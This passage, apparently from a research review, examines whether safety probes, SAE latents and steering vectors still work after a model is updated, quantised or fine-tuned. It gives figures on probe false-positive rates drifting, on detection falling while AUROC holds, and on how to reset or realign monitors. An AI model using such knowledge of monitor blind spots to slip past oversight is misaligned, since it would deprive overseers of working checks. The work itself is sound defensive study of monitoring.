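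Individual neurons barely matched between Pythia and Mamba, even though neurons, unlike directions in the residual stream, have fixed axes. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found counterparts for only 1% to 5% of neurons even between transformers that differed just in their seed. The latents that matched were at similar relative depths. A latent from layer 6 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to have its match around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. Relative depth is therefore a reasonable first guide to where a lost feature is, but it does not give the feature's direction.

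### What remains after calibration

Searching many layers for the best match is also common in the studies behind the Platonic hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this search inflates the scores of deep models. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 32-layer models have 1,024, so the deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

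Width causes a similar problem. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common global measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. Its expected value rises with the ratio of dimensions to items, even for unrelated activations. This ratio reached 8 in the picture and caption test, which used 1,024 items. The chance level of mutual nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items, so it is about 1% in this test whatever the width.

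To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the best score over all layers. Doing this many times gave a threshold c that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − c) / (1 − c), 0)

A raw score s of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, and any score below the threshold becomes zero.

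They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to which, but not on the overall shape of the space or even on the distances between neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

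*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing mutual nearest neighbours with CKA changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, the researchers found the shortest set of 1,023 links that connects all 1,024 items, then counted how many links two models shared. All 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, and agreement generally rose with model size, as it did with mutual nearest neighbours.

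They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that falls when the two models disagree on its length:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the rescaled distances in the two models, and a smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. With τ = 0.1, a 10% mismatch gives a weight of 0.39, and the calibrated score fell to 39.2% of its original value for neighbours and 34.9% for links. With τ = 0.01, both were below 6%. The scores also rose less with model size as τ got smaller.

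So the distances don't match exactly, but they may not differ by much, since a uniform mismatch of about 10% would produce roughly the same fall at τ = 0.1. Such a close match is less impressive if the distances vary little to begin with, as they often do in spaces with many dimensions.

You et al. make a good case that convergence isn't only local. For someone who relies on a probe or steering vector, though, the two papers have much the same implication, because these tools depend on a direction, and knowing which items are neighbours does not determine one. Both papers also compare vision models with language models. Two successive language models from the same developer probably have more in common, but these results don't show how much more.

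### Larger models and later versions in one family

Developers often release several sizes of a model, and building tools on the smallest would save a lot of work. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) used SVCCA and RSA, the same two measures as Lan and colleagues, to compare all the layers they had chosen from Gemma-2 2B and 9B. The best SVCCA score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the small model and layer 19 of the large one, and the best RSA score was 0.22. Early layers scored around 0.35 on SVCCA.

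Son and colleagues suggest that developers could test interpretability tools on Gemma-2 2B before "deploying them unchanged on the 9 B model". Their results do not support this for probes or steering vectors. Activations have 2,304 numbers in the 2B model and 3,584 in the 9B model, so a vector from one can't be added to an activation from the other. The scores give some reason to look for a way to translate between the two models' activations.

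Similarity also varies by subject. Lan and colleagues compared groups of related latents in layer 12 of the first Gemma 2B and layer 14 of its successor, Gemma-2 2B. Similarity, measured by SVCCA, was 0.66 for latents about people and their roles, 0.60 for emotions and 0.46 for time. For countries it was 0.39, which was not significantly better than shuffled pairings of the same latents (0.17 on average). There were only 21 country latents, so this is weak evidence that countries really differ from the other subjects. Still, a pair of models can have a high average similarity even if one group of latents has no demonstrated match.

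### Features that come and go during pretraining

A new release can also be a later checkpoint of the same training run. The two checkpoints then share their starting weights and much of their training, so features should be more likely to persist. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied which features last in models including Pythia 1B by training crosscoders on the middle layer of three checkpoints at a time.

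They tested the models on subject–verb agreement, where a model should give the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. For each latent, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change this preference at each checkpoint. They then divided the absolute effect at each checkpoint by the sum across all three checkpoints. The table gives these shares for four latents, with checkpoints labelled by the number of training tokens.

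| The latent fires on | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy on this task was already above 90% at 4 billion tokens and stayed stable after that, but the latents that mattered for it kept changing. Similarly, OLMo 1B's activations were still shifting long after its accuracy had mostly levelled off. A developer therefore can't infer from unchanged benchmark scores that a model still uses the same features.

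Features can also merge. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, Bayazit and colleagues found that some latents early in training served a single language, such as a detector for main verbs in English, while later ones worked across several. The most important latents for different languages overlapped more after 341 billion training tokens than after 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the other languages. If an English-only feature merges into a broader one, the later version has no exact equivalent of it, and a monitor moved to the broader feature would also fire on other languages.

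The table is not a reliable record of which features appeared or disappeared, for two reasons. A share near zero at a checkpoint means that the latent had little effect on this grammar task compared with the other checkpoints, but it might still fire and matter elsewhere. The crosscoders also used the kind of length penalty that can split one concept into separate latents for separate models, as Minder and colleagues showed for chat models, so some features that seem to vanish may have continued as different latents.

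### Features found in only one model

Some features may have no counterpart in a new model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for such features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. An ordinary crosscoder tends to favour shared features because they help to reconstruct both models. They therefore reserved some latents for each model and kept those latents from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. The reserved latents made up 5% of the dictionary. They chose this share in advance, so it isn't an estimate of how much the models differ.

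One of the latents reserved for Qwen controls alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Amplifying it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, and suppressing it made Qwen give a more truthful answer instead of refusing. A latent reserved for Llama made it assert American superiority. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, GPT-OSS-20B had a latent that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted material. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

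The crosscoder was forced to treat these latents as exclusive to one model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken tested separately whether they were. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's direction, and steered both models. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. All of these latents got the highest exclusivity score, meaning that the translated direction didn't reproduce the behaviour.

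Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen represents the Chinese Communist Party's views as a distinct direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still encode information about those views, but sharing the concept would not be enough to transfer a handle on this feature from Qwen to Llama.

The method is better at suggesting differences than at listing them. Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In three training runs of the crosscoder with different seeds, the broad Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the American latent appeared only twice. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that it is shared or missing.

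### The translation switch in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

Moving a handle to a new model usually means finding a new latent with the same function as the old one. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious candidates can be misleading. The team looked for latents that make a model start translating when asked to, first in Gemma 2 2B and then in Gemma 3 4B, using Google's published dictionaries with about 16,000 latents per layer.

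Nguyen and colleagues followed a search procedure from earlier work on Gemma 2. The procedure keeps latents that fire strongly and often at key points in a translation prompt, then discards any whose removal doesn't push the model's activations in a consistent direction. They ran it separately in four settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either language. By coincidence, the same number of latents in each model, 22, passed in all four settings.

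In a stricter, causal test, they set each latent to zero or doubled its strength, then measured translation quality on 862 other examples with COMET, an automatic score. A real switch should improve translations when doubled and harm them when removed. Only one latent in each model did this clearly and consistently. They then tested those two in 23 combinations of languages and instructions, including the original four.

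| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent that passed | layer 10, latent 5717 | layer 20, latent 2456 |
| COMET change when doubled, four settings | +2.33 to +5.22 | +0.59 to +2.23 |
| COMET change when removed, four settings | −0.49 to −5.85 | −3.29 to −4.15 |
| Settings significantly improved by doubling | 23 of 23 | 19 of 23 |
| Settings significantly harmed by removal | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 |

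The gains in Gemma 3 may be smaller because it made fewer errors to begin with. When Gemma 2 was asked in English to translate into Chinese, 35.6% of its outputs were not translations into Chinese. Doubling latent 5717 reduced this rate to 21.9%, and removing the latent raised it to 52.9%. Gemma 3's rate was 10.6% before any intervention.

Most of the other 21 candidates in each model had small or inconsistent effects. A few had large effects but still weren't switches. For example, removing latent 273 in layer 12 of Gemma 3 lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it also made translations worse. The model evidently uses this latent for something, and a developer who tested only removal might have chosen it as the new handle.

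The two successful latents do the same job, which is good evidence that both models have a direction for starting a translation. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the latents fire on the same text or whether one direction maps onto the other. The latents have different indices and are in different layers. The index was bound to change, but relative depth would also have been a poor guide to finding the latent in Gemma 3. Layer 10 of Gemma 2's 26 layers corresponds to about layer 13 of Gemma 3's 34, seven layers before the one that contains the latent.

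A team that relied on latent 5717 could therefore regain control on Gemma 3 by repeating the search and the causal test. But the search results depend on the dictionary. When Nguyen and colleagues first tried a Gemma 3 dictionary with fewer latents active at a time, only four latents passed the consistency filter.

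## Whether a frozen probe still reads correctly

Searching for a replacement handle after every release takes work, so a probe's owner has good reason to try the old probe first. A probe also has fewer parts that can go wrong than a latent. The probe's scores are useful only if harmful prompts still score above harmless ones and the threshold T still divides the two groups where the owner intended.

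### Ranking after quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan's monitor study tested ranking with probes trained on the chat versions of Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes covered four properties: harmful requests, personal information, requests that a model should refuse, and high-stakes situations. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of it on different subsets of the data. Duan then applied the frozen probes to altered copies of the two models, for a total of 2,520 cases.

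Some of the copies stored their weights at 8 or 4 bits. Duan made the others with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 correction consists of a 4,096-by-16 matrix B and a 16-by-4,096 matrix A. Training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers can keep the correction separate or merge it into W. QLoRA trains the correction on top of a model whose weights are already stored at 4 bits. Duan's corrections taught the models to follow general instructions, to refuse harmful requests, or to rewrite text without personal information.

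| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and LoRA holds at any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, with fewer than 7% of the quantisation cases failing, compared with more than 35% for each kind of LoRA. Almost exactly the same probes broke whether the LoRA corrections were kept separate or merged into the weights, so the cause is the change in the weights and not the way the model is served.

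Quantisation looks much safer for probes than for latents, fewer than 15% of which survived rounding to 4 bits. This is partly because Duan used better rounding methods in the monitor study. A probe also has no internal threshold that a small error could make it cross, and it sums over thousands of coordinates, so some of the rounding error probably cancels out.

The property a probe detected mattered nearly as much as the update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of the cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. The personal-information probes also started out weakest, with a median AUROC of 0.85, and 28% of their cases ended below 0.70. Duan suggests they detect a narrow detail of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad theme like harm. Some of the fine-tuning also directly changed how the models handle personal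 information. But training a model to refuse hardly affected the refusal probes, so the topic of the training data is a poor predictor of which probes will break.

A modest fall in AUROC can hide a larger loss for a strict monitor. For harmful requests, Duan found a median fall in AUROC of 0.024. The share of harmful requests that a probe could catch at a threshold chosen to flag 1% of harmless ones fell by a median of 10 percentage points. AUROC averages over every threshold, while a monitor this strict depends only on the highest harmless scores.

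Duan trained a fresh probe on the updated activations as a control in 42 cases, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Further training can even make a property easier to read. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes for truth made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on its base model, regardless of how many labelled examples the probes were trained on.

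Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found similar losses after very small fine-tunes. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and 7B to refuse, using 256 or 512 examples, and applied frozen probes that distinguish safe from unsafe prompts. Averaged over six layers, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.10 (probes that use distances to reference prompts mostly lost less). Quantisation alone lowered AUROC by at most 0.04.

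### Why a rotation need not hurt

Tsatsos found that the frozen probe ranked prompts almost as well as before, even though the safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the average safe activation is (0, 0), the average unsafe one is (2, 0), and the probe has weights (1, 0), so the average scores are 0 and 2. In the successor, the safe average stays the same and the unsafe average moves to (2, 1.15). The safety direction has turned by 30 degrees, but the average scores are still 0 and 2 because the probe ignores the second coordinate. If the spread of scores within each group also stays the same, the probe ranks prompts exactly as well as before.

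The probe does lose something if the direction turns without getting longer. The average unsafe activation would then be (1.73, 1), and the gap between the average scores would shrink from 2 to 1.73. In general, the probe keeps a share cos θ of the gap after a turn of θ degrees. Tsatsos converts this into AUROC by assuming that the scores of each group follow a bell curve with the same spread:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

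Here d is the gap between the group averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. Even in this worse case, a 30-degree turn reduces d to 1.57, which lowers the AUROC by only about 0.03, to 0.867.

On the four distilled models, cos θ was between 0.82 and 0.86, but the frozen probes kept between 88% and 98% of the gap that a freshly trained probe achieved. This suggests that part of the turn was at right angles to the probe's weights, as in the first example. The estimates are rough, with margins of 11 to 19 points. The chat versions showed no consistent pattern.

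Tsatsos built 38 other directions from distinctions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation turned these by similar amounts, so the turn wasn't specific to safety. The size of the turn also didn't predict the change in AUROC.

The frozen probes held up partly because safe and unsafe prompts became easier to separate. On distilled Llama-3.1-8B, the frozen probe scored 0.897, slightly below its 0.908 on the base model, but a new probe scored 0.930.

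The results are also less certain than the small changes imply. Tsatsos trained on only 450 prompts, and for one distilled model the confidence interval includes a fall of as much as 0.045, just short of Duan's cutoff. On a second set of prompts, OR-Bench, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, but the base models scored only 0.67 to 0.84. A classifier using only the text scored 0.64 on the same prompts. Some of what survived the update may therefore be a response to alarming words, which is easier to preserve than a representation of whether a request is actually harmful.

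The threshold already showed signs of trouble. At their default setting, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

### How a threshold fails when the ranking survives

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the threshold is 1.83 standard deviations above the new average, and 3.4% of harmless prompts exceed it. If the update raises every score by one standard deviation, 9.2% of harmless prompts exceed the threshold.

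The next table adds harmful prompts, whose scores have the same spread but a mean three standard deviations higher. In each row, both groups' scores shift by the same amount and the threshold stays fixed.

| Shift of all scores, in standard deviations | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
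| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |

AUROC is the same in every row, but the monitor could be blocking nine times as many harmless prompts as before or missing most of the harmful ones.

A change in spread has a similar effect. If the harmless scores keep the same average but their standard deviation grows by 20%, the threshold is then only 1.94 standard deviations above the average, and 2.6% of the scores exceed it.

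### Public releases that moved the false-positive rate

Shire and Kim looked for this failure in publicly released models. Their probes averaged activations over many prompt tokens instead of using only the last token's. For each model, they chose the layer where the probe worked best before the update. They repeated each measurement 1,000 times, using different harmless prompts each time to set and test the 1% threshold.

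The table gives nine of their 18 comparisons. "Detection" is the share of harmful prompts the probe flagged. The probes used two different datasets, so detection and AUROC values can be compared within a row but not always between rows.

| Update | False-positive rate, as a multiple of the old rate | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
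| Gemma-2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% to 68.1% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% to 89.8% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
| Llama-3 8B to Llama-3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Llama-3 8B to Llama-3.1 8B, chat | 2.3 | 77.3% to 83.9% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% to 42.7% | 0.909 to 0.913 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, chat | 1.2 | 73.2% to 74.1% | 0.978 to 0.977 |
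| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 1.0 | 74.3% to 69.7% | 0.979 to 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is an average of the ratios from repeated measurements, so it differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01.) A service with 100,000 harmless prompts a day would get about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. The detection rate also doubled, but only because the probe had become much less selective.

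The last row is more worrying for a safety monitor because detection fell by half and the false-positive rate fell almost to zero. This is very close to the toy case where all scores drop by one standard deviation. The release also changed how the model encodes token positions and how far back it can attend, so the new weights may not be the only cause. In the base model, the step between the same version numbers, v0.1 to v0.2, left the probe's false-positive rate almost unchanged, at 1.01 times its old value.

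The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. It at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons that started from a base model and used plain text, but in only two of the other nine, which mostly updated models that were already fine-tuned and used their chat formats. Shire and Kim say they can't tell whether the step from base model to chat model or the difference in input format is responsible, because both varied between the two groups.

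Results from OLMo-2 give some support to that conclusion. The false-positive rate on OLMo-2 rose nearly sixfold with supervised fine-tuning, then by only 5% and 6% in the next two training stages. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OLMo-2 7B, where probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. Shire and Kim also cite concurrent work on two other models, in which updates to the base model affected a frozen threshold more than later updates did. But the input to OLMo-2 also changed from plain text to a chat format at the supervised stage, so even this case doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

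The probe also got worse on the pairs that stayed in range. Between Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate rose by only 17% on ordinary prompts, but it more than doubled on safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the false-positive rate hardly changed, but detection fell by almost five points, which a test on harmless prompts alone would have missed.

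AUROC barely changed in any of the 18 comparisons, so none met Duan's criteria for failure. Representation similarity did not reveal the problem either. For the two Llama base models, the false-positive rate had tripled even though centred kernel alignment was at least 0.993 at every layer (1 means identical geometry).

### What the average and the spread explain

An update could change the distribution of scores in many ways, but two numbers describe most of the effect. Shire and Kim compare the average μ and standard deviation σ of the harmless scores before the update (μ₀, σ₀) and after it (μ₁, σ₁). They then shift and stretch each old score x to match:

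x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

The share of adjusted scores x̃ above the old threshold is the model's estimate of the new false-positive rate. Suppose the old scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new ones have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. An old score of 2 becomes 2.9, which is above a threshold of 2.33. If the scores follow a bell curve, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6.4%. The change in average alone would raise it to 3.4%.

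Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for the second group of nine updates before they had any results. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the two-number model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for a model that used only the shift. Many of these rates had barely moved, which made them easy to predict. In the 22 cases where the rate moved substantially, the shares fell to 77% and 41%, respectively. The method needs scores from the updated model, so it can explain a change but not predict it before the update.

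Experiments with LoRA suggest that some updates shift the scores more than others because they move activations further along the probe's direction. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model on general instructions and, separately, on two safety datasets. After 25 training steps on general instructions, the average harmless activation had moved by 28.9 units, measured in standard deviations of the individual coordinates. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the safety datasets, it had moved by 51.2. Both movements were nearly at right angles to the probe's direction, with cosines of −0.0013 for general instructions and 0.041 for PKU-SafeRLHF. Multiplying length by cosine gives a movement along that direction of about 0.04 units for general instructions and about 2.1 for PKU-SafeRLHF.

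Activations can move so far that even a tiny component along the probe's weights is enough to miscalibrate its threshold, which qualifies the reassuring geometric results in the previous sections. Across the layers tested, the error in the false-positive rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, was five to seven times larger after safety training than after general training. The error was largest after only 25 steps, so a provider can't assume that a short fine-tune is safe for the probe. However, these results come from single training runs on one model, and one of the two safety datasets contained some of the test prompts.

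### Resetting the threshold

If the ranking is intact, the simplest repair is to choose a new threshold. The owner keeps a set of harmless prompts, runs them through the updated model, and sets T so that the probe flags 1% of them. With 1,000 stored prompts, T ends up near the tenth-highest score. The probe's weights don't change, and nobody has to label anything new.

In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. A single reset is less exact than this average. When about ten prompts determine the threshold, the true rate is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction, so an owner who needs more precision can store more prompts.

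Resetting a probe does not always restore its old level of detection. After the update from the Mistral base model to its chat version, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts in one dataset and 62.6% in the other, down from 39.6% and 71.3% at the same false-positive rate. Its AUROC, however, fell by less than 0.006. In the other comparisons, detection stayed close to its old level or improved.

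The stored prompts also have to resemble the ones the owner originally set the threshold for. Tsatsos shows that a threshold can carry over poorly between datasets, even without a model update. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

The owner can also reset the threshold T from live traffic, which is always up to date, by keeping T's rank. If 2% of all traffic scored above T before the update, the owner moves T until 2% does so afterwards. This works as long as the share of harmful prompts stays constant. When Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5%, harmful prompts took up more of the top ranks and pushed the threshold higher. Detection then fell to between 21% and 32%, depending on the dataset and model. The monitor would therefore become less sensitive as harmful traffic increased.

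Owners face a different problem if they use live traffic to recalculate the averages and standard deviations that put the probe's inputs on a common scale. Shire and Kim's original averages came from training data that was half harmful, so an input of zero meant a point midway between the harmful and harmless groups. Live traffic is almost entirely harmless, so averages based on it put harmless prompts at zero, which moves all scores towards the threshold. In their test, the false-positive rate rose to between 5 and 24 times its target. With balanced data, it stayed between 1.0 and 1.7 times the target.

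### Realigning the activations

A new threshold can't help much if the probe no longer ranks examples well. Duan's repair for this case keeps the probe and its threshold but changes the activations the probe receives. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, then fits an alignment map A that carries each new activation h′ back towards the old one. The frozen probe then reads A·h′ instead of h′. Fitting A requires the old model or saved activations from it.

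Duan tested the map on 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair, and it repaired all 111. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. This standard is generous, since a probe that started at 0.95 could pass at 0.71, but typical results were much better. For personal information, fine-tuning had lowered AUROC by 0.13 to 0.15, and the map restored it to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the improvement came from a real correspondence between the two models.

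*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found the same kind of drift in models that were still training. Frozen probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps, and a map fitted without labels restored them in all nine cases. A map that could only rotate the activations recovered about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest required stretching or shearing the activations along roughly 16 to 64 directions.

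These studies judged the repair by how well the probes worked as classifiers, not by whether an old threshold still flagged the intended share of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim tested the threshold using two kinds of map. Ridge regression allows any linear map but penalises large coefficients, while the Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. They applied each to 27 updates, nine from each of their two public groups and nine LoRA fine-tunes of their own. Both maps kept AUROC high, although it hadn't needed repair in these models. But the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 updates with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes.

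One possible reason is that regression tends to pull its predictions towards the average. If a map reduces the spread of harmless scores by 10%, a threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the mean is now 2.59 above it, and the false-positive rate drops from 1% to about 0.5%. The ranking would hardly change. Shire and Kim registered several predictions based on this idea, with mixed results, so this is at best part of the explanation.

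A map and a threshold reset fix different faults, so a probe's owner may need both. The map can restore a lost ranking, but the owner should then remeasure the false-positive rate and probably reset the threshold. For the public releases that Shire and Kim tested, the reset alone would have been enough.

### Why the studies disagree about ranking

Duan found a large fall in AUROC in about 45% of the fine-tuning cases. Shire and Kim found no large fall in 18 comparisons, and Tsatsos found none in eight. The studies differ in several ways, some of which matter less than one might expect.

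The choice of properties explains only a little. Tsatsos studied harmful requests, as did Shire and Kim, while Duan also included personal information, the most fragile property. But Duan's probes for harmful requests often failed too. They had 226 large drops, and all the quantisation cases together had only 16, so at least 210 came from fine-tuning, half of the 420 fine-tuning cases for this property. Duan took the prompts for harmful requests from WildGuardMix, a dataset that Shire and Kim also used in most of their comparisons.

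The choice of layer probably contributes more. Duan pooled six fixed layers, while the other two studies chose the layer where the probe had worked best. Shire and Kim found that AUROC fell by up to 0.106 at other layers. But in eight of ten comparisons, the largest fall at any layer was below 0.05, so poorly chosen layers can't account for most of Duan's failures.

The type of update seems a more likely explanation. Most of the updates in the other two studies were public releases, which developers train on large and varied data, whereas Duan's fine-tunes were narrow. Bakker and Louizos also used narrow fine-tunes and found substantial losses. But narrow fine-tuning doesn't always damage the probe's ranking. Shire and Kim's nine fine-tunes used the same LoRA rank as Duan's, and the median fall in AUROC was only 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037.

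Duan's results also differ from those of Bakker and Louizos, who used prompts from the same test set as Duan's refusal probes and, in one case, the same model. Duan's refusal probes had median losses of 0.01 or less after fine-tuning, while theirs lost 0.05 to 0.08 on Qwen2.5-7B. Part of the gap could come from comparing Duan's median with their average, which a few bad layers can shift without affecting the median.

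The remaining difference is the token position. Duan read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or the user's message. The last position comes just before the model starts its answer, so its activation probably reflects both what the prompt says and how the model is about to respond, which fine-tuning aims to change. An average over many tokens depends more on the content of the prompt, which stays the same, and smooths out changes at individual positions.

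Shire and Kim have some evidence that token position matters. When they repeated the chat-format comparisons using the last position instead of averaging, AUROC fell by as much as 0.048 for OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning, where it had risen slightly with averaging. The thresholds also behaved differently. For the Llama chat models, the false-positive rate had doubled with averaging but fell by at least half with the last position. However, they also changed the layer and training settings for this test, so token position may not be the whole cause.

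The most likely explanation is narrow fine-tuning combined with reading the last token, but none of these studies varies one factor while holding the others fixed. Refitting Duan's probes on averaged activations and applying them to the same fine-tuned models would show how much the token position matters. Until then, anyone using a last-token probe has more reason than most to check its ranking as well as its threshold after a narrow fine-tune.

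## Whether a steering vector still has its effect

A probe at layer 14 depends only on what the model computes up to that layer, so an update to the later layers can't affect it. A steering vector at layer 14 depends on the later layers as well, because they turn the altered activation into text. The vector also needs more checks than a probe after an update, because it should still change the behaviour as much as it did before and leave the text fluent.

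### What has to hold after an update

A steering vector keeps its effect in a new model version only if its direction still produces the same behaviour, it is added at a suitable layer, its strength suits the size of that version's activations, and the later layers respond to it as before.

Tsatsos's frozen probes still worked well when the safety direction turned, but steering is in principle more sensitive to such a turn. If the right direction turns by 30 degrees, an old vector of length 1 pushes the activation 0.87 units along the new direction and 0.5 units at right angles to it. The later layers, unlike a probe, also respond to the sideways part, which may change something else, such as the topic.

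The best layer for steering differs between models. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that, across many behaviours, layer 13 was best for Llama-2-7b-chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-chat. A vector that works at one layer also may not work at a later one. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's maths answers, training each vector separately for a single layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change caused by a vector still pointed in a consistent direction one layer later, but it soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. The owner therefore has to search for the best layer again when a release changes the number of layers, as Qwen3.5 did.

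Fine-tuning can also change what the later layers do with a vector. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned a model to notice when a vector had been added to its activations. It then fitted two functions, one for the original model and one for the fine-tuned model, to predict how an added vector changes a later layer. Adding the change predicted for the fine-tuned model triggered detection, but adding the one predicted for the original model did not. The same vector therefore changed the later layer differently after fine-tuning. This is an extreme case, because the training targeted how the model reacts to added vectors.

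### Strength relative to activations

Each attention and MLP block rescales its input to a standard size before using it. The effect of a steering vector therefore depends roughly on how far it turns the activation, and the same vector turns a longer activation less. The table shows this for a vector of length 8 at right angles to the activation.

| Length of the activation | Added vector as a share of it | Turn |
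|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 39° |
| 20 | 40% | 22° |
| 40 | 20% | 11° |

The same vector steers the model about half as strongly if an update doubles the activations from 20 to 40, and almost twice as strongly if the update halves them instead. With the stronger steering, the model may start to ramble or repeat itself.

One remedy is to express strength as a fraction of the typical activation length. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, do this in a study of persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy or rudeness:

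h′ = h + c μ v/‖v‖

Here μ is the average activation length at the chosen layer of the model being steered, and c is the fraction. With c = 0.4, the added vector has length 8 when μ is 20 and length 16 when μ is 40, so the activation turns by 22 degrees in both cases.

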